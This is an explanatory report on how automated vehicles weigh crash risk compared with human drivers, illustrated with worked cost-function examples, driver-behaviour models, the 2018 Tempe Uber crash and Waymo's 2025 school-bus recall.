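# How automated vehicles weigh crash risk, how their judgements differ from human ones, and what regulators can do

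## How an automated vehicle makes a driving decision

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The most important difference among these vehicles is who counts as the driver. With driver assistance, the car steers or brakes, but a human remains the driver and has to watch the road. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is on, so even someone behind the wheel is not driving. Regulators make the same distinction. The first worldwide rules for automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, exclude assisted systems, CTV News reported.

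WRD 3.0, a current example of driver assistance, is a system that the Chinese company WeRide supplies to carmakers for ordinary cars such as the 2027 AION i60 (WeRide press release, *WRD 3.0 Secures Ninth Championship Title*, 2026). WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 of these systems by the end of September 2026, according to its third-quarter results (*截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). It sells the system as "L2++/L3". At level 2 in the industry's numbering, the human supervises throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions and alerts the human to take over when those conditions end. Because the label covers both levels, an owner needs to know which one the car is operating at in any given moment.

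The obvious example of a company using an ADS is Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary whose taxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Every ADS has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its engineers designed it. Customers notice this domain through the map of where the service runs. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo's service area covers more than 900 square kilometres in Phoenix, more than 860 in San Francisco and 130 in Dallas, as cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Operators expand their service areas piece by piece. In October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. The service area is only part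 of the design domain, so a street inside it can fall outside the domain for an hour because of fog.

### Driverless vehicles in service

The best-documented driverless vehicles are robotaxis, which carry passengers for a fare. CTV News reported that the International Energy Agency counted 8,000 of them in China and the United States in 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. By late 2026, the figures for just four companies added up to more than 10,000, although those figures do not all measure the same thing.

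Waymo has the largest of the four fleets. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports service in 15 American metropolitan areas.

Tesla's working fleet is harder to count. The Texas vehicle register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on 17 November, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Just over half of the Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. The same report cautions that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers yet. The gap between registered cars and cars in service seems to be large. By the end of November the register held 1,107 Cybercabs, and riders had logged 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers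 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). On 2 December the Cybercab was running only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

The other two companies are Chinese. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, according to its quarterly filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and its zone in Guangzhou alone now exceeds 1,000 square kilometres. WeRide reported more than 2,300 at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Neither total separates cars with no staff aboard from cars that still carry a safety operator, so these four companies probably have well under 10,000 robotaxis driving without staff on a given day. That estimate excludes Baidu's service, Apollo Go. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, measures it in cities and distance instead of cars: 30 cities by October, and more than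 390 million kilometres of automated driving since the service began.

### Slowing for a pedestrian

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 40 km/h along a shopping street, and a person is standing at the kerb, facing the road. Most human drivers would slow down a little. A traditional, modular automated driving system (ADS) does the same by working through five stages, which it repeats many times a second.

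A driving decision starts with sensing. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Software merges the signals and works out where the car is on the road. At this stage, a pedestrian might appear in the data as an upright cluster of points and pixels, about 1.7 metres tall and a metre from the edge of the lane, which the software has not yet identified as a person.

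In the classification stage, a neural network trained on labelled examples assigns the cluster to one of a fixed list of categories (pedestrian, cyclist, car, lorry, traffic cone and so on) and attaches a score, such as 0.97 for "pedestrian". The output is a labelled box with a position, a size and a speed. In a strictly modular design, the later stages work only from the label and the box, so they have no other information about the person.

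The software then predicts where the box will move over the next few seconds. It usually produces several possible movements, each with a probability, such as a 95% chance of the pedestrian staying put and a 5% chance of the pedestrian stepping into the road.

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's next path and speed. It generates a set of candidates, such as holding 40 km/h, slowing to 25 km/h or stopping. A formula called a cost function gives each candidate a score, and the planner chooses the one with the lowest score. The formula typically adds up the danger of a collision, lost time, harsh braking and breaches of traffic law.

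Control carries out the choice by converting the path into brake pressure, motor torque and steering angle, and correcting for any drift. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data. If the pedestrian turns round to look in a shop window, the 5% drops and the car picks up speed.

The danger term in the cost function is what engineers call risk: the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over the possible collisions. In symbols, for collisions numbered *i*,

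R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ

where *p* is the probability and *h* the harm. Some invented numbers show how this works at the kerb. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 7 metres from 25 km/h. Say that, if the pedestrian does step out, the car hits him or her with probability 0.6 at the higher speed and 0.1 at the lower one. Put the harm at 100 units for the fast impact and 30 for the slow one, and charge 1 unit for the time lost by slowing and 4 for stopping.

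| Candidate | Probability of collision | Harm | Risk | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 40 km/h | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 100 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Slow to 25 km/h | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 30 | 0.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Stop | 0 | – | 0 | 4 | 4.00 |

The planner slows down. If the prediction were 1% instead of 5% and nothing else changed, holding speed would have the lower penalty, 0.60 against 1.03 for slowing, so the car would continue at 40. With these numbers, the decision switches at a little under 2%. A small error in the prediction can therefore change the decision, and so can a different penalty for delay, which someone has to choose because no sensor can measure it.

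Many newer systems have no such table. They use a learned driving policy, a neural network that turns sensor data into a path without hand-written rules for each case. WeRide's "one-stage end-to-end" WRD 3.0 is an example. Engineers train these networks on recorded or simulated driving, and Pony AI uses simulation to take its system beyond what human recordings contain. Such a network may slow at the kerb because the drivers in the recordings slowed, or because slowing scored well in simulation. It still trades delay against injury, but the trade-off is spread across millions of numerical weights, so an engineer cannot look up the 5% or the penalty for a lost second unless the designers have added outputs that report them.

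### The safety argument and the ethical challenge

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, written before driverless fleets had reached any size, Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy (2019) consider whether any of this amounts to deciding in the sense in which a driver decides. The paper is a conceptual study of how people describe machine driving, and it doesn't report an experiment or analyse any particular vehicle's software. Cunneen and colleagues worry that a description that catches on early shapes laws, headlines and public fear, as they think happened with genetically modified food and nanotechnology. They find two descriptions in use, which contradict each other about the quality of the machine's decisions.

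The optimistic view, called the safety argument, is that handing the driving to machines should save a great many lives, so governments should encourage it. Human error plays a part in the great majority of crashes (94% in the American estimate that advocates usually quote). Human drivers get tired, drunk and distracted, and they misjudge what they see. A computer may also misjudge what it sees, but it doesn't have the other three problems.

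Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy accept that automated vehicles will probably be safer in the long run, but they object that the argument for their safety compares the machine with the worst human decisions and leaves out the enormous number of good ones. They cite a 1984 calculation that a person could drive 13,000 kilometres a year for fifty years with a better than 99% chance of survival. Automated vehicles remove drunk driving as a cause of death, but they have yet to show that they can match a sober, attentive person on a wet roundabout, and they must do that before removing drunkenness is a net gain. They also introduce crashes caused by sensor errors, software bugs, misclassified objects and hardware faults. Cunneen and colleagues suggest that if drunk, tired and distracted drivers were left out of the human statistics, the remaining drivers might be better than any machine expected at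 the time.

The argument for comparing an automated driving system (ADS) with an ideal sober driver is logically sound, but it proves less than its proponents seem to want. The traffic that an ADS replaces includes drunk drivers, so the average over all drivers is a fair comparison when estimating how many people die. The sober driver is the right comparison when asking whether a careful person gives up some safety by getting into a robotaxi.

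The pessimistic description is the ethical challenge, which the paper associates mainly with the philosopher Patrick Lin. On this view, a vehicle's choices affect things people value, such as the lives of children, cyclists, other people and animals, even if its software only sorts objects by size and shape. Without moral understanding, it will treat a moral situation as a geometry problem. Noah Goodall, an engineer who takes a similar view, adds that even a perfectly working vehicle will sometimes crash, that some crashes require an ethical choice, and that there is no obvious way to write human ethics in code. Industry usually replied that such cases are too rare to be worth the engineering, and Lin answered that rarity does not excuse leaving them out.

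The paper agrees that morally loaded situations will arise, but it rejects the picture of the vehicle as a defective moral person. Lin tests the vehicle with trolley dilemmas, thought experiments that philosophers devised for human minds, and so treats two quite different kinds of driving intelligence as one. The planner at the kerb compared 3.00 with 1.15, without judging what a life was worth. Anything moral in that comparison comes from the people who designed it and the people who judge it afterwards. Describing the car as having or lacking a conscience invites headlines about "killer cars" and draws attention away from things an investigator could find out: how the vehicle classified the people in front of it, what its designers told it to do in such a case, and whether the response was fixed in advance or learned in training.

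The paper proposes replacing the two descriptions with a single account of which decisions a given system can and cannot make. It calls the gaps *decisional limitations*, which are things a human driver can take into account but the machine cannot, because the machine has no category or value for them. Its main example is that a machine cannot label what is on the road "in terms of human values and moral understanding".

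This seems close to Lin's view, and the paper keeps more of the ethical challenge than its criticism of that challenge suggests. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb is a six-year-old holding a football. If the vehicle's only category for people on foot is "pedestrian", the child gets the same label as an adult waiting for a bus. The vehicle's prediction may still differ, since children are shorter and move differently, but the label omits the reason many drivers would give for slowing further, which is that the pedestrian is a child. Engineers can partly fix this by adding a category, but someone must still decide how much more caution a child should get and who should be delayed as a result.

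The kerb example also shows where the paper goes too far. Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy write as if a vehicle without moral intelligence works only with quantities such as size, mass and speed. Yet the cost function in the example weighted a serious impact a hundred times as heavily as a short delay, and that ratio is a human value judgement. The vehicle applies the ratio thousands of times a trip without understanding it, and the passengers have probably never heard of it.

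### What driverless fleets have made testable

A 2019 paper called the safety argument "purely hypothetical" and predicted that it would stay unverifiable for some time. The paper cited a comparison between about 1.5 million automated miles and the 3 trillion ordinary miles driven each year in the United States. The automated miles came mostly from open roads in good weather. Goodall had calculated that a vehicle would need to drive 725,000 miles on representative roads, with no crash and no human help, to show with 99% confidence that it crashed less often than human drivers. The 2019 paper called for 1.7 million accident-free miles in varied weather.

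Automated vehicles have now driven enough miles for researchers to assess their safety. Kothari reports that Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, over 270 times Goodall's figure. Tesla puts its total at 10 million but doesn't make clear whether that includes miles under human supervision. Fleets of this size have crashes, so requiring a crash-free record is no longer a useful test. Comparing crash rates is a better one, and researchers have enough data to do this for the more common kinds of crash.

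Some of the paper's other claims can now be tested too. It predicted that sensor faults and classification errors would cause new kinds of crash, and investigators with access to a vehicle's logs can now look for these one by one. Decisional limitations can also be tested. For example, researchers can use a test track or a year of recordings to find out whether a vehicle gives a child more room than an adult, without needing a theory of machine morality. The debate had already begun to shift towards such practical questions. *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* (2020) urged ethicists to leave the trolley cases and study machine perception, classification, data privacy and how people and vehicles interact.

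The paper's requirement for varied weather is harder to meet with mileage alone. Operators choose the design domain and streets in which their robotaxis drive, and can keep them parked in bad conditions. Human drivers' figures include driving on black ice and unlit country roads. Comparing the two records requires human miles from the same streets and weather, and an allowance for minor human crashes that never reach a police report (up to 59.7%, according to one study in the paper).

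## How human drivers judge crash risk

A human driver passing the pedestrian at the kerb would probably slow down much as the planner did, but without calculating a probability. Drivers keep a margin around the car, notice how quickly objects grow in their view, and act when another road user does something unexpected. Researchers have modelled these habits, partly to give engineers a human standard for assessing automated vehicles.

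### Keeping a margin

The psychologists Gibson and Crooks proposed that a driver perceives a "field of safe travel", made up of the paths the car could take unimpeded. Näätänen and Summala later added that drivers tolerate some risk and correct their speed or position only when the risk they feel rises above a threshold.

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned this theory into a formula. Their model lays a grid over the road ahead and gives each square a cost, which is high for a parked car and zero for clear tarmac. It also gives each square a value for how likely the driver feels the car is to end up there in the next few seconds. This second set of values is the driver's risk field. Perceived risk is the two multiplied together and summed over the grid:

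C = Σ cost(x, y) × field(x, y)

At a distance *s* along the car's path, the field has

height = p(s − vt)²  and  width = (m + k|δ|)s + c

where *v* is speed, *t* is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, δ is the steering angle, and the other letters are constants. The field therefore reaches further ahead as the car speeds up. It also widens in a bend, because people steer less precisely when they turn the wheel further.

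This is close to the engineers' definition of risk. But a planner picks the path that scores best, while Kolekar's simulated driver holds a preferred speed until C passes a personal threshold, then slows or steers just enough to bring C back below it. In the kerb example, holding 40 km/h carried a risk of 3.00 and slowing to 25 km/h carried 0.15. A driver with a threshold of 1 would slow to a speed between the two and hold it.

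Kolekar and colleagues set the model's constants using data from one volunteer, a 25-year-old man, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times fast. They then ran the model in seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, parked cars and oncoming traffic, and compared its behaviour with published studies of real drivers. The model slowed for tight bends and moved away from parked cars, as people do. But the comparison covered only the direction of such trends, not exact paths, and data from one volunteer are weak evidence that a model is human-like.

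The model's failures show that drivers use knowledge that is missing from the model. After overtaking, it did not return fully to its own lane, because it counted only physical objects as risks. It would speed up at a junction because there is more open road, whereas a person would slow down in case a car came. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding an artificial penalty for junctions, which would require someone to supply this knowledge by hand.

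If drivers do accept risk up to a threshold, they may offset some of any added safety by driving less cautiously. Kolekar and colleagues cite studies in which people drove faster on wider lanes, and faster still when the car helped them stay in lane.

### Looming and surprise

Drivers judge how fast they are closing on another vehicle largely from looming, the rate at which the vehicle grows in their view. For a vehicle of width W at distance d, closing at speed v, the visual angle grows by roughly Wv/d² radians per second. A car 1.8 metres wide, closing at 10 metres per second, looms at about 0.011 radians per second at 40 metres and 0.045 at 20 metres. Because halving the distance quadruples this rate, a slow car far ahead hardly seems to change at first, then seems to grow suddenly as the driver gets close. Brake lights also help drivers respond. In the simulator study *The effect of an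 occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, drivers responded later to a gently slowing car when its brake lights did not come on.

Looming does not always make a driver brake hard. A driver approaching a queue at a red light expects the car in front to appear larger and its brake lights to come on. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore measure response time from the first surprising evidence, meaning the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectations. An older approach gave drivers fixed response times of about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one and 1.5 for a sudden intrusion.

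Engström and colleagues, who work at Waymo, used an American project that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their everyday driving. They selected 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was unimpaired and looking ahead. Annotators marked the first surprising evidence in the video, then the moment when looming reached 0.05 radians per second, by which time the danger should have been plain. The gap between the two is the ramp-up time, and the fitted line was

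response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

Drivers respond in 0.63 seconds on average when a danger is obvious at once, and in about 1.6 seconds when it takes two seconds to become clear. The formula also explained 62% of the variation in average response time across four simulator experiments, where the averages ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. Four averages are a weak test, and the 0.05 cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The general pattern has better support from an earlier meta-analysis of drivers responding to a braking car, in which the initial gap between the two vehicles explained 88% of the variation in average response time.

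In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) break the delay before a driver brakes into steps. In one typical run, their simulated driver is following 1.5 seconds behind another car at 54 km/h when that car brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking. Surprise then takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the level that triggers a new plan, and moving the foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds. In those 1.4 seconds the driver's car covers 21 metres.

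The simulated driver also assumes that other people will follow the rules until they visibly break them. Without that assumption, it would take evasive action against cars passing in the next lane. The assumption makes it possible to drive in ordinary traffic, but it also slows the driver's response when somebody does break a rule.

### The last seconds before a crash

In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put 64 people in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each participant drove at 40 mph for about 13 uneventful minutes before an oncoming car drifted into their lane, on course to hit them 5.15 seconds later. Each person faced this only once, so nobody could learn to expect it.

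When the other car cut right across the lane, it left a gap on the side nearest the centre of the road, and 19 of 21 drivers escaped. When it came only partly into the lane, 20 of 21 got past on the kerb side. In the third version it headed straight for the driver, and 19 of 22 crashed. Drivers in this version had as much time as the others but could not tell which way the car would go. The three who escaped steered towards the centre without braking, which would have caused a collision if the other car had turned back into its own lane.

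Drivers typically first braked or steered 3.5 to 4 seconds after the drift began, which left them little more than a second. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the same sequence as stimulus, wait, response. The Leeds simulator was basic and nobody was in danger, so the differences between the groups are more reliable than the exact times.

Schumann and colleagues' model crashed in 82.3% of runs of the head-on version, but in 51.6% when it could evaluate ten times as many plans. This suggests that some of these crashes happen because people cannot think through enough options in time. Faster computing might help an automated vehicle evaluate more options, but it would still have to predict where the other car was going.

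Braking is the usual response in many emergencies. In *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System*, drivers braked in 216 of 250 encounters with a car running a red light. Evidence from real crashes is less clear. One study that Johnson and colleagues review found that 32% of drivers took evasive action, while another found that all drivers did. Unlike surveys and virtual-reality studies of moral dilemmas, none of these experiments offered a choice between victims, so they cannot show how often drivers face one. The drivers were trying to avoid a crash with about a second left, which is hardly enough time to compare one person's life with another's.

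### An attentive driver as a benchmark

Waymo has used the surprise-based timing to build NIEON, a simulated driver whose name stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) defines NIEON as a driver who is neither sleepy nor intoxicated and who looks through the windscreen at the path ahead throughout the conflict. NIEON is more consistently attentive than any real person. The response-time model determines when it reacts, and a second model determines how it brakes and steers.

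Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 of them, the simulated Waymo vehicle had to take urgent action because of someone else's mistake. It avoided 12 of these collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The Waymo vehicle cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, against 84% for NIEON. A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, and Waymo built both drivers.

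Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark for new software. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the software must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in every group of test scenarios. Waymo gives NIEON a quicker response in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests harder to pass.

NIEON starts each conflict at the speed the automated vehicle was already travelling. It can therefore show whether an attentive person would have braked sooner, but not whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly.

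On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo vehicle with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, says she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo. She reported minor injuries. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the vehicle braked to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

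Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, said that a careful driver would have slowed down during the school drop-off or avoided the street. He pointed out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

A rough calculation supports his point about speed. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 253 (289 minus 36), which is enough to stop a car that starts at just under 16 mph. If the Waymo had been doing 15 mph when it began braking, it would probably have stopped before reaching the girl. The modelled human, who slowed only to 14 mph, would have needed to start at about 10 mph, or slightly more. NIEON cannot show whether most careful drivers would have been going that slowly.

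Waymo has developed a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) reports that ReD simulates a driver's choice between braking and swerving, and can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. That brings it closer to the "competent and careful driver" that several laws use as a standard.

### What drivers do well without noticing

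Experienced drivers do many things without much thought, such as slowing down near a school before any child is in sight. They check whether a pedestrian has looked up from a phone, and take a wave of the hand as permission to go. They also know when to break a rule, for example to get round a broken-down van by crossing a solid line.

Drivers manage much of their crash risk by negotiating with each other. A driver who wants to merge edges over, and the driver behind either leaves room or closes the gap. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* simulates two merging drivers who communicate, each with their own risk threshold. Changing a driver's threshold made that driver more aggressive or more cautious. Johnson and colleagues suggest that drivers could signal to each other even in an emergency, because steering early towards the kerb could encourage an oncoming driver to return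 to the correct lane.

These decisions rarely appear in crash statistics because, when they work, no crash occurs. Automated vehicles can anticipate some dangers too. In Waymo's simulations of the Chandler crashes, its vehicle prevented more than half of the avoidable ones without an urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing for a car about to turn across its path.

### Where drivers fail

NIEON leaves out the most familiar human failing, not looking at the road. Engström and colleagues excluded 14 of the 60 conflicts they examined closely because the driver's eyes were off the road. Distraction and following too closely are among the main causes of rear-end collisions, which made up 32.5% of US crashes in 2019, according to *A Simulation-Based Study of the Effect of Brake Light Flashing Frequency*. Taking away drivers' phones may not prevent distraction, since Scanlon and colleagues cite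 research in which drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to do something else distracting.

Alcohol and fatigue slow a driver's response even when the driver is looking at the road. Police reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired.

Any delay in responding is more dangerous at higher speeds. With the 1.4-second response in Schumann's example and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 43 metres from 60 km/h.

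Drivers' overconfidence is understandable, because bad habits rarely lead to a crash. Americans have a police-reported collision about once every half a million miles (800,000 kilometres), according to a figure quoted by Scanlon and colleagues. For someone who drives 13,000 kilometres a year, that is roughly one collision every sixty years. A person can follow other cars too closely for decades and take the lack of crashes as proof of skill.

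Human drivers also vary from day to day, while vehicles running the same software tend to repeat the same mistake. In November 2026, US regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

| | Human driver | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
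| Reaction time | About 0.6 s for a sudden danger when alert; longer when the danger builds slowly | Avoided more collisions than the model of an alert human in Waymo's own tests |
| Attention | Lapses with distraction, drink and fatigue | Constant, but limited to what the sensors detect |
| Consistency | Varies between people and from day to day | Similar across a fleet, so one fault can affect thousands of vehicles |
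| Use of context | Broad, including gestures, local knowledge and when to bend a rule | Limited to what engineers have built in or the system has learned |
| Ability to give reasons | Can explain a decision, though memory may be unreliable | Modular systems can log labels and scores; learned policies reveal less |

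## What the vehicle recognises on the road and what it misses

An automated vehicle can respond only to what its software has picked out of the sensor data, whereas a human driver can respond to a situation without being able to name everything in it. In a modular system, the software mostly picks out labelled objects, so if a label is missing or wrong, the later stages of the decision are based on a mistake.

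### How labels and tracking shape predictions

Besides putting a labelled box around each object, the software tracks it by matching each new box with those from a moment before. It needs this history because a single sighting may not show which way something is going. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers only 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the software needs several sightings to tell someone crossing the road from someone standing in it.

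The label also affects the prediction. Software will usually predict that a box labelled "car" will continue along its traffic lane, but may predict that the same box will cross the lane if it is labelled "pedestrian". Suppose a network scores a shape at 0.40 for "bicycle", 0.35 for "car" and 0.25 for "unknown" (invented numbers). If the software passes on only the top label, the prediction stage treats the shape as a bicycle and has no information about the uncertainty. A slight change in viewing angle could change the label to "car", and the predicted path would change too.

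The planner cannot correct such an error. If the software in the kerb example had labelled the pedestrian as a post, the planner would have calculated a zero chance of the pedestrian stepping out, instead of 5%, and therefore zero risk in holding 40 km/h. The car would have kept its speed however carefully its designers had set the penalties.

Software can also label an object correctly but miss its social or legal meaning. For example, it may label a police officer directing traffic as a pedestrian without recognising that drivers have to obey the officer's hand signals. A vehicle can also respond correctly at first, then stop doing so even though the situation hasn't changed. Waymo's vehicles often stopped for school buses and then passed them. This differs from the Tempe crash, in which the software never consistently classified what it had detected.

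### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 pm, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental automated driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). There was no marked crossing where Herzberg was walking.

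Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software used this label to predict the object's path. The software gave each vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane a "goal", normally to travel along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

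The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The labels then changed as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
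| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road, but until 1.2 seconds before the crash the software predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the object's movement history, so each change left it with a single position and no evidence that she was moving sideways. Even when a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted movement along the lane, because that was the goal it had assigned her.

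Labelling the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough, because Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still project their path from their speed, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In effect, Uber's engineers had assumed that people would cross only where they were supposed to. A human driver who couldn't tell what was ahead could still have noticed that it was moving across the road.

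The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so its engineers had limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard again and the operator had a chance to act. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

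A rough calculation shows how these choices affected the crash. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at the full 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The wrong prediction contributed more to the crash than the one-second delay, because to stop within both limits the car would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that a bicycle would carry on along the next lane.

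The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had it switch off whenever the ADS was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

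The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk among the contributing factors. The operator was there because Uber expected its software to fail sometimes, and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel lacks that protection.

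Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Repeating a route is a poor way to find a category the system lacks, because the situation that would reveal the gap may rarely occur.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. While these are in use, other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle with no human operator approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The vehicle stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

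The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. Waymo's vehicles were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents were highly likely to have occurred.

By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 Waymo violations. In one, according to Carrier Management (2025), a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would do so and whether it had a software fix.

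Waymo explained the fault in the recall notice it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. These features are useful when a city bus is pulling out from a stop, but while a Waymo was waiting for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle and move the car out of the way.

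The software had included these features for some time without causing this problem. The problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo rolled it out widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting Waymo as being in the way, as if the penalty for blocking the bus had become larger than the penalty for passing it.

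The vehicles had detected the buses, and in many cases they had slowed or stopped as the law requires. They then moved off while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. A human driver who has stopped for children has reason to wait until they are clear. Waymo's software gave the progress of the bus priority over that reason.

Waymo engineers traced the fault in October while investigating a rise in these incidents. The company updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November, before the formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. The new software no longer prioritises keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

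The update did not end the violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had changed the software. Some of those vehicles may not yet have received the update, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials knew of at least three incidents after the rollout had finished.

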